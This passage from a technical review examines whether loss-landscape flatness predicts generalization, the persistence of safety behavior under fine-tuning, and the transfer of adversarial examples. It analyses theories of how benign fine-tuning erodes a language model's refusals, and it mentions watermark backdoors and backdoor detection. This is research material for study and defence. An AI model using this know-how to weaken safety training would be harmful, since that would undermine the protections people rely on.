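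These distances are tiny for a large model. With 7.6 billion weights, the noise vector has a length of about 0.003 × √(7.6 × 10⁹), or 260. The model tolerates random moves of that length, but the theorem guarantees a score of at least 0.5 only for moves about 68,000 times shorter, or about 0.0038. Adam's first step at a learning rate of 10⁻⁵ would move the weights about 0.87, over 200 times the guaranteed distance. Training with Gaussian noise can widen the tolerated region about fivefold, but this increases the guaranteed distance only to about 0.019.

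No proof can tighten the bound under these assumptions, because the cliff satisfies all of them and meets the bound exactly. The same gap appears in curvature. In a model with n weights, if the Hessian has no negative eigenvalues, its top eigenvalue can equal its trace, which is n times the average curvature. The loss along that top direction would then reach a given level at 1/√n of the distance it takes along a typical random direction.

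The guarantee also covers only the average over noisy copies of the fine-tuned model, so the fine-tuned model itself could score lower. *Certified Neural Network Watermarks with Randomized Smoothing* (Bansal, Chiang and colleagues, 2022) deals with this by making noise part of the test. Its watermark is a backdoor that a model's owner plants to recognize stolen copies by their answers to a secret set of trigger images. During training, the owner adds noise to the weights whenever the network trains on the trigger images. To check a suspect model, the owner adds noise to several copies of its weights and takes their median accuracy on the trigger images. After any weight change no longer than σ, that median is at least the 16th percentile of the noisy copies' accuracy before the change.

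Bansal and colleagues used ResNet-18, an image classifier with about 11 million weights, and training noise with σ up to 1. They considered the certified distance substantial relative to the distances worth certifying. The theorem doesn't apply to tests without noise, but the watermark still resisted removal better than earlier ones in those tests. They also found that attacks with more training or a higher learning rate removed the watermark faster and moved the weights farther. Distance is therefore a reasonable rough measure of an attack's strength, even when the certified distance is too short to cover a realistic attack.

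The theorem also holds for noise with covariance matrix Σ, with √(dᵀΣ⁻¹d) in place of ‖d‖/σ. If a model tolerates large noise in a particular direction, the guarantee therefore covers larger weight changes in that direction. To choose a Σ that extends the guarantee for future fine-tuning, the developer would need to know roughly which direction fine-tuning will move the weights, and using directional curvature requires the same knowledge.

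The theorem therefore guarantees little for an ordinary language model. The case for using random-direction flatness in practice instead assumes that benign fine-tuning does about as much damage as random noise of the same length.

### Drift into the sensitive directions

If that assumption held, benign fine-tuning would hardly ever harm safety. For example, if the safety behavior is sensitive to changes in only 1,000 directions out of 7.6 billion, a random update has about 0.036% of its length in those directions.

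Real fine-tuning can do much more damage. Fine-tuning all the weights of Qwen3-1.7B on 100 grade-school mathematics problems raised its average harmfulness from 1.24 to 3.42 on a scale from 1 to 5. The same kind of training raised Llama-3.2-3B's score only from 1.11 to 1.38.

The Alignment Instability Condition, a theory published in February 2026, offers an explanation. It treats the small overlap between a random update and the sensitive directions as false reassurance, because fine-tuning can start out harmlessly and then curve toward them. Write F for the Fisher information matrix of the safety behavior, computed on harmful requests and the model's answers to them. Write g for the gradient of the fine-tuning loss at the starting weights, H for the Hessian of that loss, and P for the projection onto the sensitive directions, which are the top eigenvectors of F. The condition has three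 parts:

1. **Low-rank sensitivity.** The large eigenvalues of F belong to a small number of directions, and the remaining eigenvalues add up to at most a small number ε.
2. **Initial orthogonality.** The fine-tuning gradient starts almost perpendicular to the sensitive directions: ‖Pg‖ ≤ ε.
3. **Curvature coupling.** The curvature of the fine-tuning loss turns the path toward the sensitive directions: ‖F^½PHg‖ ≥ γ, for some positive γ.

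The derivation treats training as a smooth path w(t) that always moves straight downhill on the fine-tuning loss, so its velocity is minus the gradient. For small steps of gradient descent, t is the learning rate times the number of steps. The velocity starts at −g. As the weights move, the gradient changes at a rate of −Hg, so the path has an acceleration of +Hg. After time t, the weights have moved by

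d(t) ≈ −tg + ½t²Hg

The second part of the condition implies that the first term has almost no component in the sensitive directions. The third part implies that the second term does have a component there, which grows with t². Weighted by F^½, the drift into the sensitive directions is at least about ½γt². The safety loss is approximately ½dᵀFd, which is half the square of the weighted drift. It should therefore be at least about ⅛γ²t⁴, and doubling the training time would multiply it by sixteen.

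This can happen with only two weights, x and y. Let the safety loss be 50x², which is sensitive to x and unaffected by y, and let the fine-tuning loss be y + xy. At the origin, the fine-tuning gradient points entirely along y, but as y falls, the xy term creates a slope along x that pushes x upward. The middle column of the table below shows the resulting safety loss. The other two columns are for runs that start with a slope along x equal to 5% of the slope along y.

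| Training time t | Slight initial push toward positive x | No initial push | Slight initial push toward negative x |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.0050 | 0.0013 | 0.0000 |
| 0.2 | 0.045 | 0.020 | 0.0050 |
| 0.4 | 0.52 | 0.33 | 0.18 |

With no initial push, the loss grows about sixteenfold each time t doubles. Without the xy term it would stay at zero.

More generally, coupling requires the fine-tuning loss to mix sensitive and harmless directions. If H mapped every harmless direction to another harmless one, Hg would be harmless and γ would be zero. The theory assumes that γ is positive but doesn't prove it for any language model, so the damage is inevitable only where the coupling exists.

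*Suspicious Alignment of SGD* (Deng, Liao and colleagues, 2026) gives evidence that gradients can turn toward sharp directions during training. It analyzes stochastic gradient descent on losses with a few very sharp directions. The gradient's overlap with those directions tended to fall at first, then rose and settled at a high level, so the first gradient may be a poor guide to the whole training run. But these are sharp directions of the training loss, whereas the Alignment Instability Condition requires training on one loss to move the weights into the sharp directions of another.

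### A gap in the quartic law

The three parts of the condition do not guarantee quartic damage. The network f(x) = w₂·relu(w₁x) is a counterexample. Its weights start at (1, 1), and the behavior to preserve is an output of 1 at x = 1. Raising both weights together changes the output, so the sensitive direction is (1, 1). Raising one weight and lowering the other by the same small amount leaves the output unchanged to first order.

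Fine-tuning on the loss ½(w₂² − w₁²) starts with the gradient g = (−1, 1), which is perpendicular to the sensitive direction, while Hg = (1, 1) lies along it. All three parts of the condition hold, with ε = 0 and γ = 2, so the predicted loss is ½t⁴. But the weights follow the path w₁ = eᵗ, w₂ = e⁻ᵗ, so their product stays at 1 and the behavior never changes.

The path drifts into the original sensitive direction, as the theory predicts, because it follows the valley of good solutions, which curves that way. A straight path perpendicular to that direction avoids the drift but does more harm here. It leads to weights (1 + s, 1 − s), whose output is 1 − s², so the loss is ½s⁴.

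The proof goes wrong where it approximates the true safety loss with ½dᵀFd. This leaves an error that can grow as t³, which for small t is larger than the t⁴ term the proof keeps. In the counterexample, the error completely cancels the predicted damage.

A second version of the theorem allows the sensitive directions to rotate during training. It requires γ to exceed a constant that depends on how fast they rotate, and the counterexample doesn't meet this requirement. Rotation has an effect of the same order as the drift, t², so it can determine whether any damage occurs, although the theory presents it as a minor correction.

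The counterexample is artificial, and it does not refute one of the theory's practical conclusions. A defense that computes the sensitive directions once and keeps every update perpendicular to them can still fail, because those directions change as the weights change.

### The other assumptions

The theory assumes that the starting model is optimal, meaning its answers already follow the ideal distribution for the safety behavior. The safety loss therefore has no slope at the starting point, and the Fisher matrix gives its curvature. Real safety-trained models still comply with some harmful requests, so their safety loss may well have a slope. If it does, fine-tuning could improve safety, or it could worsen safety in proportion to t, which is much faster at first than t⁴.

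A weaker version of the assumption requires only that the loss rise at least as fast as the Fisher formula implies, which again rules out improvement. We could instead define the starting model as ideal, but then the loss would measure change rather than harm. *Drift-Constrained Optimization* (2026) separates change from harm. It measures how far a fine-tuned model's outputs have moved from those of a fixed reference model, limits that distance, and treats the direction of movement as the remaining choice. Two updates can move the model equally far from the reference even if one strengthens refusals and the other weakens them.

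The quartic formula applies only for sufficiently small t, and the theory doesn't give a threshold. But t can also be too small, unless the gradient starts exactly perpendicular to the sensitive directions. The first-order term is proportional to t and the drift to t², so the first-order term is larger at the very beginning. In the earlier table, a slight push toward positive x makes the loss grow only about ninefold between t = 0.1 and t = 0.2. With the opposite push, the two terms almost cancel at t = 0.1 and the loss is practically zero. A clean quartic curve can appear only after the drift overtakes the first-order term and before the approximation breaks down, and for a given model there may be no such period.

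As the table shows, damage under the quartic law starts more slowly than quadratic damage, because t⁴ is much smaller than t² when t is small. The theory predicts a delay followed by rapid damage, whereas fine-tuning that overlaps with the sensitive directions from the start causes damage sooner.

### What experiments have tested

The experiments that accompany the theory don't test the quartic rate, because they measure harmfulness after fine-tuning and don't track the safety loss during training. They also use a new Overlap Score, which measures how far a completed update reaches into the sensitive directions, but not how that overlap grew. The theory's proponents argue that the quartic law explains why safety sometimes collapses suddenly. Sudden collapse is weak evidence for the law, because a smooth change in the model's probabilities can also look sudden when the test only counts refusals.

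To test this directly, a researcher could fine-tune a model with plain gradient descent, save copies at steps 10, 20, 40 and 80, and measure how far each copy's answers to harmful requests diverge from the original model's. Each time the number of steps doubles, quartic growth would multiply the divergence by about sixteen, while ordinary first-order overlap would multiply it by about four.

Researchers could also measure the coupling strength γ. Hg is a single Hessian-vector product, and Granziol and Juarev computed one in seconds for a model with 32 billion weights, although the theory's proponents call the second-order calculation computationally prohibitive. Researchers can then estimate Hg's effect on the safety behavior by moving the weights slightly along Hg and recording how the probabilities of the model's answers change.

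Low-rank sensitivity has more direct support, although the accompanying measurement is weaker evidence than it appears. It estimated F from the gradients of 100 safe answers, each compressed to 4,096 numbers. A matrix built from 100 gradients can't have more than 100 nonzero eigenvalues, so some concentration was guaranteed. *When Safety Routing Breaks* (2026) provides a more useful comparison, in which the curvature was concentrated in fewer directions for safety than for general ability.

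The same work suggests that treating F as fixed is a poor approximation. After benign fine-tuning, the safety landscape remained flatter than the baseline in most middle layers but began to sharpen again in the final blocks. Refusals fell much more than accuracy on SciQ, a science quiz, which dropped by only about 10%. If curvature rises during fine-tuning, a forecast from the original F will underestimate the harm from later steps in the same directions.

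Curvature may not be the best explanation. *Alignment Dynamics in LLM Fine-Tuning* (2026) also criticizes first-order geometric accounts as static, but its own theory is about the model's outputs rather than its weights. In that theory, the main force on safety depends on whether the fine-tuning data resembles the model's aligned answers or its non-aligned ones. The theory also predicts that a model that has lost its safety behavior will relearn it faster than it first learned it. The smoothing bound and the quartic law don't cover this recovery, only how far the behavior falls.

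### Two theories, one landscape

The smoothing bound and the Alignment Instability Condition are mathematically compatible. Suppose again that the safety behavior depends on 1,000 directions out of 7.6 billion, each with curvature 22, and that the loss is flat in all the others. Gaussian noise with σ = 0.003 moves the weights a distance of about 260 and raises the safety loss by 0.1. An update that lies entirely in the sensitive directions causes the same rise after moving the weights 0.095. If 1% of the update's length lies in those directions, it must move the weights 9.5 to cause that rise.

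The dispute is over how large that percentage is in real fine-tuning. The optimistic argument depends on benign updates staying close to the 0.036% expected of random noise. Under the Alignment Instability Condition, the share can start that low and then grow during training. The smoothing bound can't settle this because it covers every direction equally, so it must allow for the worst one.

Under either theory, flattening the landscape should let fine-tuning run longer before it does the same damage, but how much longer depends on the theory. If a model tolerates noise five times as large with the same rise in loss, its average curvature has fallen 25-fold. If curvature in the sensitive directions also falls 25-fold and the path of fine-tuning doesn't change, fine-tuning can run five times as long when damage grows with t², but only about 2.2 times as long when damage grows with t⁴.

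## Surveys of trained networks: does flatness track generalization?

In theory, flat networks can generalize badly and sharp ones can generalize well. To find out how often this happens, researchers survey many networks that they train or download. They rank the networks by sharpness on training data and by error on test data, then check how well the two rankings agree.

Most surveys report Kendall's rank correlation, τ. Across all pairs of networks, τ is the share in which the sharper network has the higher test error minus the share in which it doesn't. It is 1 if the flatter network always generalizes better, −1 if the sharper one always does, and 0 if sharpness predicts no better than chance. A τ of 0.4 means that the flatter network generalizes better in 70% of pairs.

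The result depends heavily on which networks go into the pool. Take six made-up image classifiers, three of them trained with augmentation, which means training on randomly altered copies of the images:

| | Sharpness | Test error |
|---|---|---|
| Without augmentation | 1, 2, 3 | 10%, 11%, 12% |
| With augmentation | 4, 5, 6 | 5%, 6%, 7% |

Within each group, where the networks share a training recipe, τ is 1. But in all nine pairs that mix the groups, the sharper network has the lower error. The flatter network therefore has the lower error in only six of the 15 pairs, and τ for the whole pool is −0.2. This kind of reversal is called Simpson's paradox.

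### Batch size and the first large survey

The modern debate began with batch size, the number of examples in each training step. According to *Efficiently Seeking Flat Minima for Better Generalization in Fine-Tuning Large Language Models* (2025), Keskar and colleagues (2017) found that larger batches tended to increase both sharpness and generalization error. This is a correlation across one training setting, batch size, which could affect each quantity separately.

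In *Fantastic Generalization Measures and Where to Find Them*, Jiang, Neyshabur and colleagues (2019) trained over 10,000 convolutional networks, systematically varying many settings, and compared more than 40 measures. To limit confounding, their main score averages Kendall's τ over comparisons in which only one setting changes. Sharpness-based measures were among the best predictors of generalization.

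The success was only partial. Two of the measures combined sharpness with the weight norm, as the PAC-Bayes bound suggests. *How Far Can Sharpness and Complexity Jointly Explain Generalization?* (2026) notes that they scored only 0.360 and 0.398, and that removing the norm made little difference. Andriushchenko and colleagues also cite the criticism that the protocol can hide failures. A measure that ranks networks correctly for most settings and backwards for one can still have a good average.

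### Larger networks and shifted data

Andriushchenko and colleagues asked whether the correlation between flatness and generalization holds for transformers, large datasets and fine-tuned models. They tested a strong hypothesis, that sharpness correlates closely with test error, and a weak one, that the flattest networks generalize well even if some sharp ones do too.

Their main measure was adaptive worst-case sharpness with a small radius, such as 0.2% of each weight's size. They computed it with and without normalizing the network's raw output scores. Normalization is meant to correct for confidence, which can make a network look flat.

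The table shows τ for this measure. Each cell gives the value with normalization first, then the value without it.

| Pool | Ordinary test data | Shifted test data |
|---|---|---|
| 56 vision transformers trained on ImageNet | 0.08, −0.42 | −0.07, −0.41 |
| 72 CLIP image models, 71 of them fine-tuned on ImageNet | 0.04, 0.20 | −0.41, −0.58 |
| 50 BERT language models fine-tuned on MNLI | 0.04, 0.04 | −0.09, −0.24 |
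| ResNet-18 networks trained on CIFAR-10 | 0.30, −0.36 | 0.18, −0.42 |
| Vision transformers trained on CIFAR-10 | −0.20, −0.68 | −0.23, −0.63 |

The shifted data for the first two pools are ImageNet-A, a set of difficult natural photos. For the last two, they are corrupted images. For BERT, they are part of HANS, a test of whether a model relies on shared words when judging if one sentence follows from another.

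The 56 ImageNet transformers had test errors from 21.8% to 37.2%, so there were real differences to predict. Normalized sharpness mostly separated the networks trained with dropout or stochastic depth, which randomly switch off parts of the network, from the rest, rather than ranking them by error. The choice of definition could also reverse the sign of the correlation. For average-case sharpness at the smallest radius tested, τ was 0.46 with normalization and −0.55 without it on the same networks. In a related pool of networks first trained on a larger version of ImageNet, all twelve combinations of measure and radius gave negative correlations.

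The BERT pool has the fewest confounders because the models differed only in their random seeds. They scored almost the same on MNLI, but on one part of HANS their accuracy ranged from 5% to 55%. Worst-case sharpness barely predicted which models had learned the better rule. Average-case sharpness correlated more strongly, but sharper models tended to do better, contrary to the flatness hypothesis (τ as low as −0.58).

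Andriushchenko and colleagues then considered three possible reasons why flatness had failed to predict generalization: the transformer architecture, the size of ImageNet, and networks that had stopped short of a minimum. They trained 200 ResNets and 200 small vision transformers on CIFAR-10 and kept only those with at most 1% training error. Among ResNets with the same augmentation settings, flatness correlated strongly with better generalization. The correlation did not hold across groups with different settings, much as in the six-network example. For the transformers, all 48 combinations of definition and radius gave a negative τ on ordinary test images.

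### The learning rate behind the correlation

Sharpness correlated more reliably with the learning rate than with test error. Higher learning rates produced flatter networks, so whether flatter networks generalized better depended on whether a high learning rate reduced test error.

A high learning rate often helps when training a ResNet from scratch. But when fine-tuning CLIP, which learned from a far larger dataset than ImageNet, it moves the model further from features that work on unusual images. The networks fine-tuned at low learning rates kept more of those features and also ended up sharper. Among the fine-tuned networks, sharpness therefore looks like a by-product of a lower learning rate.

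This also weakens the older evidence. Andriushchenko and colleagues argue that learning rate, batch size, momentum and weight decay all influence training through the amount of random noise in its steps. A survey that varies all four may therefore be measuring one trend several times.

They also used a simple model to show that no single definition of sharpness can suit every dataset. Each of the model's coefficients is the product of two weights. With a suitable adaptive scaling, average-case sharpness is the sum of the coefficients' absolute values, and worst-case sharpness is the largest absolute value. The coefficients (3, 0, 0) are therefore flatter than (1.5, 1.5, 1.5) by average-case sharpness (3 against 4.5) but sharper by worst-case sharpness (3 against 1.5). Average-case sharpness is the better guide if the true rule uses only a few inputs, and worst-case sharpness is better if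 it uses many inputs about equally. In 200 such models trained on a rule with few relevant inputs, average-case sharpness reached a τ of about 0.8. Nobody knows which measure is appropriate for a vision transformer on real images.

### Sharper networks that behave better

Mason-Williams, Mason-Williams and Yannakoudakis (2025), in *A Function-Centric Perspective on Flat and Sharp Minima*, dealt with confounding by matching their networks. They used ten random seeds, and for each seed trained one network under each of six conditions, with the same starting weights and the same order of data. Their pools covered ResNet-18, VGG-19 and vision transformers on CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 and TinyImageNet. These are the averages for ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10, with training accuracy worked out from the reported gap:

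| Training condition | Training accuracy | Test accuracy | Fisher–Rao norm | Relative Flatness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline | 100% | 72.0% | 0.032 | 35 |
| Weight decay | 100% | 72.1% | 0.065 | 60 |
| SAM | 100% | 79.4% | 0.107 | 75 |
| Weight decay and SAM | 100% | 80.2% | 0.127 | 89 |
| Augmentation | 99.0% | 88.6% | 3.94 | 2,903 |
| Augmentation and SAM | 97.7% | 90.8% | 5.57 | 4,971 |

For both sharpness measures, a higher value means a sharper network, despite the name of the second. Across the six averages, test accuracy rises with every increase in sharpness, the opposite of what we would expect if flatness predicted generalization. The sharpest condition was also the best on the study's other tests. Accuracy on corrupted images rose from 58.6% to 71.4%, and disagreement between networks with different seeds fell from 28.2% to 6.9% of test images. The gap between confidence and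 accuracy shrank from 0.186 to 0.014.

That last figure suggests another explanation, which is that some of the baseline's flatness may just reflect confidence. The baseline networks were badly overconfident. Their training loss was only about 0.0001, and the paper's formula for the Fisher–Rao norm uses the gradient of the loss, which shrinks toward zero as the loss does. In Andriushchenko and colleagues' ResNet pool, normalizing the outputs changed τ from −0.36 to 0.30, but Mason-Williams and colleagues' measures include no such correction.

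Incomplete training adds to the problem. On TinyImageNet, the networks trained with augmentation got only about 71% of the training images right, compared with nearly 100% for the baseline, so they were not at comparable minima. SAM alone is a fairer comparison because training accuracy was the same. It improved test accuracy by 7.4 points on CIFAR-10, where the Fisher–Rao norm tripled, and by 3.4 points on TinyImageNet, where the networks became slightly flatter. SAM can evidently help whether or not these measures fall, which fits Wen and colleagues' finding that its benefits don't come only from flatness.

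A sweep over SAM's radius ρ did not reveal an ideal level of sharpness either. Test accuracy on CIFAR-10 rose from 73.3% at ρ = 0.0025 to 83.5% at ρ = 0.25 as the networks became much sharper. The networks were even sharper at ρ = 0.5 by the Fisher–Rao norm, but accuracy fell to 62.9%.

Mason-Williams and colleagues propose that sharpness reflects the complexity of the function a network has learned. To test this, they trained small networks to separate two rings of points and moved the rings closer together. Every network classified all the test points correctly, but sharpness rose as the gap narrowed. Networks that memorized random labels in the same task were much sharper still. A sharp minimum can therefore result from either memorization or a correct rule that needs a tight boundary.

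The results partly agree with earlier surveys, because among networks trained without regularization, flatter ones had smaller generalization gaps. This pattern disappeared among networks trained with augmentation and SAM.

### Replies and newer surveys

da Silva, Dangel and Oore (2025), in *Hide & Seek*, blame the measure for the poor results on transformers. A transformer's attention scores depend on the product of two weight matrices. Multiplying one by any invertible matrix and adjusting the other to compensate leaves every output unchanged. Adaptive sharpness corrects for stretching individual weights, but not for this much larger family of changes. For an attention head with 64 dimensions, the family has 64 × 64 = 4,096 free parameters.

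Their alternative, geodesic sharpness, treats all equivalent settings of the weights as one point and measures the rise in loss along curved paths between such points. They report that it correlates strongly with generalization in transformers for images and text. If the correlation holds in other sets of trained networks, the failure that Andriushchenko and colleagues found was partly due to how sharpness was measured.

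*Rényi Sharpness* also reports that its measure correlates more strongly with generalization than older measures do. But the paper tries different values of a parameter in its measure, α, and plots the one with the highest correlation. This gives the new measure an advantage unless the same α also works on networks that weren't used to choose it.

*How Far Can Sharpness and Complexity Jointly Explain Generalization?* tests 16 combinations of a sharpness measure and a complexity measure. It considers only pairs of networks in which one is both flatter and simpler than the other, and measures how often the flatter, simpler network has the larger gap between test and training loss. This contradiction rate would be about 50% with random guessing.

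The size of the weight change made the largest difference. For ResNet-18 without batch normalization, the Hessian's trace combined with the weight norm gave a contradiction rate of 49.5%. Measuring sharpness with random noise half the size of each weight lowered the rate to 3.4%. When the researchers pooled different architectures, the weight norm no longer worked well, giving a rate of 29.9%. Replacing it with the size of the network's outputs reduced the rate to 2.1%, though WideResNet without batch normalization still had a rate of 31.3%.

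These are the most encouraging results for flatness among the newer surveys, but larger noise can't fully explain them. Andriushchenko and colleagues also tried noise of 40% on their ResNets and got a τ of −0.31 with test error. The newer survey uses a gap in loss instead of test error, and each confident mistake adds heavily to the test loss of a network with large outputs. Output size may therefore predict the gap partly because the loss itself depends on output size. The contradiction rate also leaves out every pair in which one network is flatter and the other simpler.

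Some narrower surveys still find that flatter networks generalize better. *From Sharpness to Better Generalization for Speech Deepfake Detection* (2025) found that sharper detectors made more errors on unseen collections of recordings, although the strength of the correlation varied. It covered only 24 detectors, some trained with SAM and the others with the optimizer Adam. SAM made the detectors flatter and more accurate, so the correlation may mostly reflect the difference between the two groups.

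There is little evidence on language models. *Efficiently Seeking Flat Minima for Better Generalization in Fine-Tuning Large Language Models* notes that hardly anyone has examined the correlation between flatness and generalization for LoRA, a popular method that fine-tunes a small set of added weights. Following a single pretraining run is a poor substitute for a survey. Kalra and colleagues saw curvature climb to the edge of stability during GPT-style pretraining, so among checkpoints from the rising part of such a run, the later, better-trained ones would also be sharper.

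### Measuring volume instead

In *Position*, Zhang and Louis (2025) argue that many measures computed from trained weights are fragile. When they trained ResNet-50 on pictures of clothing and switched optimizers, one norm of the weights fell from about 10⁵ to 10⁻¹, while test error hardly changed. Another measure, which combines average-case sharpness with the weight norm, was more stable but gave nearly the same values for three datasets of very different difficulty. A measure based on the probability that random weights fit the training data ranked the datasets correctly. But it doesn't depend on how training went, so it can't be used to tell which of two networks trained on the same data is better.

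Scherlis and Belrose estimate a similar probability for the region around one particular trained network. Their region contains the weights that can be reached in a straight line from the trained ones without the outputs changing by more than 0.01 nats of Kullback–Leibler divergence. The basic method has three steps:

1. Pick a random direction in weight space.
2. Search along it for the distance r at which the outputs have changed too much.
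3. Repeat, average rⁿ over the directions, where n is the number of weights, and multiply by a known constant to get the volume.

The exponent makes the average very hard to estimate. With 3.4 million weights, a direction in which the region extends 1% farther contributes about 10^14,700 times as much volume, and random sampling almost never finds the longest directions. Scherlis and Belrose therefore sample flatter directions more often, using the squared gradients that Adam already stores, and correct for the uneven sampling. They also weight the region by the distribution of starting weights, because some regions extend infinitely far. The result is still best read as a lower bound, because the estimate can be far too low, while the chance of overestimating the volume by a factor of 10^m is at most 1 in 10^m.

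They tested whether volume reflects generalization by training two image classifiers with 3.4 million weights on CIFAR-10. One was trained normally. The other was also trained to misclassify a separate "poison" set of images, so that it would fit the training data but generalize badly. At the end of training, the poisoned network had the smaller estimated volume. The difference appeared even on clean training images, where the two networks behaved indistinguishably.

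For much of training, though, the poisoned network had the larger volume. Volume tends to shrink as a network learns, and poisoning at first only slowed learning. The order reversed around step 30,000, when the poisoned network began to overfit and its losses on the validation and poison images diverged. Volume is therefore a misleading guide to generalization unless the networks fit their training data about equally well. The experiment also compares only two networks, and its volume estimates are lower bounds, so a difference between them doesn't prove that the true volumes differ in the same way.

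Scherlis and Belrose hope that volume estimates will eventually help detect backdoors and other hidden behavior. They also suggest estimating the volume of a single behavior by measuring output changes only on a narrow set of inputs, such as mathematics problems.

### From many networks to one behavior

Predicting persistence means comparing behaviors within one network, such as its refusals and its coding ability. These come from the same training run, so differences in learning rate or augmentation between networks can't explain why one behavior is flatter than another. But a correlation across networks doesn't determine the correlation across behaviors. Similarly, in the six-network example, τ was 1 within each group but −0.2 for the whole pool.

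Most surveys also measure sharpness on the average loss over all the training data, which can hide large differences in a single behavior. The BERT models, for example, had nearly the same average performance but very different accuracy on HANS. The confidence problem also affects comparisons between the sharpness of refusals and that of coding ability, because the behavior the model performs more confidently can look flatter even if fine-tuning removes both equally easily.

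Surveys of generalization also don't continue training the networks after measuring them, so no value of τ between flatness and test error would show whether flat behaviors survive fine-tuning. The rescaled networks described earlier generalize identically but lose a behavior at rates that differ fiftyfold.

The CLIP pool comes closest to testing persistence, because fine-tuning could damage abilities the original model already had. The flatter networks in this pool tended to do worse on unusual images. But Andriushchenko and colleagues measured sharpness after fine-tuning, using the new task's loss. To predict which abilities would persist, they would have had to measure sharpness before fine-tuning, using a loss that reflects the original abilities.

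## Experiments on adversarial examples that transfer between models

Flatness may also predict whether adversarial examples, which are inputs altered slightly to cause errors, work on networks other than the one they were made on. For images, attackers usually limit the change to each pixel so that people hardly notice it. An attacker without the target network's weights can make the example on another network, called the surrogate, and hope it also fools the target. This often works even when the two networks have different architectures. The attack success rate here is the share of altered images that the target misclassifies.

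Researchers make two separate claims about flatness and transfer:

- An adversarial example transfers better if it lies in a flat region of input space, where the surrogate's loss stays high when the pixels change a little more.
- An adversarial example transfers better if the surrogate's weights lie in a flat region of weight space.

The literature sometimes fails to distinguish flatness over a model's parameters from flatness over its inputs. For instance, *Enhancing Adversarial Transferability by Balancing Exploration and Exploitation with Gradient-Guided Sampling* (2025) defines a flat maximum in terms of small changes to the model's parameters, but cites methods that search for flatness over inputs.

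### Flat regions of input space

Suppose the surrogate's loss has two peaks, a narrow one with a loss of 10 − 100s² and a broad one with a loss of 9 − s², where s is the distance from the top. The example at the narrow peak works better against the surrogate. But if both peaks are shifted by 0.3 in the target, that example has a loss of 1 there, while the one from the broad peak has a loss of 8.91. This argument assumes that the target's landscape is a shifted copy of the surrogate's, much like the assumption about training and test loss that Chen and colleagues questioned.

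Ge, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *Boosting Adversarial Transferability by Achieving Flat Local Maxima*, tested the idea on 1,000 images similar to those in ImageNet. They penalized the attack for sharpness, which they defined as the steepest slope of the loss near the altered image. To save computation, they used the slope at a random nearby point instead of searching for the steepest one. With Inception-v3, a convolutional image classifier, as the surrogate, the penalty raised average success on seven other networks by 5.3 percentage points for a basic attack and 7.2 points for an attack with momentum.

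Their full method, Penalizing Gradient Norm (PGN), also averages over 20 random nearby points at each step. The table shows success rates for examples made on Inception-v3. The last column is for a network that was trained on adversarial examples to resist them, which is called adversarial training.

| Attack | Inception-v3 | Inception-v4 | ResNet-101 | Adversarially trained Inception-ResNet-v2 |
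|---|---|---|---|---|
| Momentum | 100% | 51.0% | 49.0% | 10.9% |
| Momentum with variance tuning | 100% | 74.8% | 65.5% | 25.0% |
| RAP, an earlier flatness-seeking attack | 99.9% | 84.5% | 76.5% | 31.9% |
| PGN | 100% | 90.6% | 81.2% | 45.3% |

The flatness penalty can account for only part of PGN's lead of almost 40 points over the momentum attack on Inception-v4. Like PGN, variance tuning samples 20 nearby points to steady the attack's direction, and it closes more than half of the gap without a flatness penalty. The gains of 5.3 and 7.2 points are a cleaner estimate of what the penalty adds.

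PGN worked best on normally trained networks when it sampled from a neighborhood three times as wide as the largest allowed change to a pixel. The flatness that helped therefore covered a wide region, which the curvature at a single point may describe poorly. A moderate penalty also worked better than a strong one. An attacker needs the loss to be high as well as flat, and a strong penalty can make it flatter but lower.

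To show that PGN finds flatter regions, Ge and colleagues plotted the loss around examples made from a few images. *Boosting the Local Invariance for Better Adversarial Transferability* (2025) directly measured average-case sharpness over inputs. Its method lowered sharpness and raised success for all five attacks it modified. But the method was designed to increase local invariance, which also rose, so the experiment doesn't isolate flatness as the cause of the higher success.

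Ge and colleagues acknowledged that they had no theory linking flatness to transfer, and *Boosting Adversarial Transferability with Low-Cost Optimization via Maximin Expected Flatness* (2024) acknowledged the same gap. Both started from an analogy with generalization, in which the altered image corresponds to the weights and new networks correspond to new data. Flatness is an unreliable guide to generalization, so the analogy is weak support for a link between flatness and transfer.

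In *Transferability Bound Theory*, Fan, Li and colleagues (2024) argued that flatter adversarial examples, by which they mean only those where the loss has a smaller slope, need not transfer better. They bounded the change in loss when an example moves from the surrogate to the target. For an alteration of a given size, the bound depends on how differently the two networks treat the original image, and on the slope and curvature of the surrogate's loss at the altered image. They use the function sin(x²) to show that points with the same slope can differ in curvature. Its peaks near x = 1.25 and x = 2.80 have the same height and zero slope, but their curvatures are −6.3 and −31.4.

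The first peak is flatter by the usual definition, so the theory is a better argument against measuring flatness by the slope at one point than against flatness itself. The attack that Fan and colleagues recommend penalizes the slope at random points around the example, much as PGN does. If the slope is close to zero throughout a neighborhood, the curvature there must be small too.

Another difficulty is that a region can be flat for the surrogate model but not for the target. *Beyond Deceptive Flatness* (2025) attributes some failed transfers to examples that seem to lie in flat regions but have overfitted to the surrogate, and it combines two measures of flatness to avoid such examples.

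### Flat surrogates

In *Going Further*, Gubri, Cordy and Le Traon (2023) studied the surrogate's weights. Earlier researchers had noticed that adversarial examples transfer better when they are made on a partly trained surrogate than on a fully trained one. Gubri and colleagues trained a ResNet-50 on CIFAR-10 for 150 epochs, or passes through the data, and cut the learning rate tenfold at epochs 50 and 100. They made adversarial examples at every epoch and tested them on ten other networks.

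For every target, transfer success peaked between epochs 51 and 55, just after the first learning rate cut. The trace and top eigenvalue of the surrogate's Hessian dropped abruptly at the same time. Sharpness then rose slowly, and success fell. When the researchers moved a single cut to a different epoch, the peak moved with it. With a constant learning rate, success did not peak. Their explanation is that a high learning rate makes the weights bounce between the sides of a valley in the loss landscape. The cut lets the weights descend into the valley, but with further training they settle into a narrow hole, where the features are too specific to that network.

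They also tested the rival explanation that networks first learn robust features, which survive small changes to the image, and later learn brittle ones. If so, a surrogate trained on data with mostly brittle features should improve as training continues. Instead, its success peaked and then declined, much like that of a surrogate trained on mostly robust features.

These results tie the peak to the learning rate, but they don't establish that sharpness causes it, because cutting the learning rate changes the loss, the sharpness and the features together. The pattern also depended on the target model. In a similar experiment on ImageNet, success against two vision transformers stayed low and had no late decline.

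Gubri and colleagues then trained surrogates with SAM, which explicitly seeks flat regions of weight space. The table gives average success on ten target models, with ResNet-50 as the surrogate.

| Surrogate's training | CIFAR-10 | ImageNet |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary, to the end | 56.1% | 17.8% |
| Ordinary, stopped early | 70.2% | 20.0% |
| Average of weights from late in training | 60.3% | 20.8% |
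| Mild adversarial training | 62.5% | 49.7% |
| SAM with ρ = 0.3 | 85.5% | 48.8% |

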